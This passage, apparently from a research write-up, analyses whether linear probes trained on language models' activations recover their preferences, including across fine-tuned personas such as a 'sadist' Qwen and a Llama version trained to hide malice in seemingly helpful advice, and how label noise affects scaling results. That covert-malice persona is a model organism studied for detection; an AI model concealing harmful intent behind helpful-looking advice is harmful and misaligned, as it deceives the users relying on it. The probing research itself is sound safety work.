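Transfer between the two versions of Qwen was close to zero. The Assistant's probe scored −0.10 on the fine-tuned sadist, and the sadist's probe scored +0.05 on the Assistant. Noise in the test labels can't explain the lack of a strong positive relationship. The sadist's labels have a reliability of at least 0.50, so correcting for noise would move −0.10 no further than −0.14. But judging these scores by the standard used for the evil persona also requires the correlation between the two sets of utilities. The sadist ranks harmful topics highest and maths lowest, roughly the reverse of the Assistant's ranking. If the utilities correlated at −0.5, for example, a score of −0.10 would be well above the baseline.

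Fine-tuning doesn't always prevent a probe from transferring. Gilg and colleagues applied a probe trained on the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B to eleven versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to have particular characters. In every case, the probe's predictions had a higher correlation with the fine-tuned model's utilities than the original model's utilities did. For a version trained to hide malice in seemingly helpful advice, the correlation was 0.25 for the probe and −0.14 for the original utilities. As with the evil persona, label noise can't explain that difference in sign, but it could explain a small advantage for the more ordinary characters. If the original model's labels had a reliability of 0.8, a probe that captured its preferences perfectly would have a correlation 12% higher than the original utilities would, such as 0.67 instead of 0.60.

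### Larger models and cleaner labels

Gilg and colleagues note that the smaller Gemma may compress different personas' preferences into a shared set of features, while a larger model like Qwen may keep them separate. Their results can't show whether model size is the reason, because the personas were also created differently. Gemma's evil persona came from a prompt, and Qwen's sadist came from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Gemma on the same sadist data would remove one of the differences between the two cases.

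The two models' scores for the default Assistant are easier to compare. Qwen scored 0.943 and Gemma scored 0.867, which rises to about 0.89 after correcting for label error. Even if Qwen's labels contained no random error, label noise would explain only about a third of the gap. The rest must come from differences in the models' activations, the probes, or how predictable their preferences are.

The trend that Mazeika and colleagues report is harder to interpret. Across 23 models, fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better in models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (correlation 0.756). Their probes also improved with model size, starting near chance on the smallest Llama model. They interpret this as utility representations emerging with scale.

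Part of the trend could come from cleaner labels in larger models. Suppose a perfect predictor could match 65% of a small model's choices and 92% of a large model's, and each model's probe has a true correlation of 0.8 with that model's utilities. If the utilities and predictions are normally distributed, the probes would get about 62% of the small model's choices right and 78% of the large model's, even though they predict utilities equally well. The small model's probe also learns from noisier choices, which would lower its true correlation.

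As the models grew, the probes and the direct fit both improved and the gap between them narrowed, so cleaner labels probably don't explain all of the probes' improvement. However, the evidence comes from three Llama models from different releases, and noise in the training choices could have widened the gap for the small ones.

Comparing models with equally good labels would separate the two explanations. Researchers could replace a random share of the 70-billion-parameter model's answers with coin flips until its fitted utilities predicted its held-out choices no better than the smallest model's utilities predict its own. They could then train a new probe on the degraded answers and test it on equally degraded ones. If the new probe's accuracy fell to near chance, the small model's poor result would be weak evidence about that model's activations. If the new probe still did clearly better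 than the small model's probe, the larger model's activations would probably contain utility information that is missing from the smaller model's activations or harder to extract from them. Collecting more answers to improve the small model's labels would be a more natural experiment, but it would only work if the model's inconsistency is random, because more answers can't reveal a single ranking that the model doesn't have.
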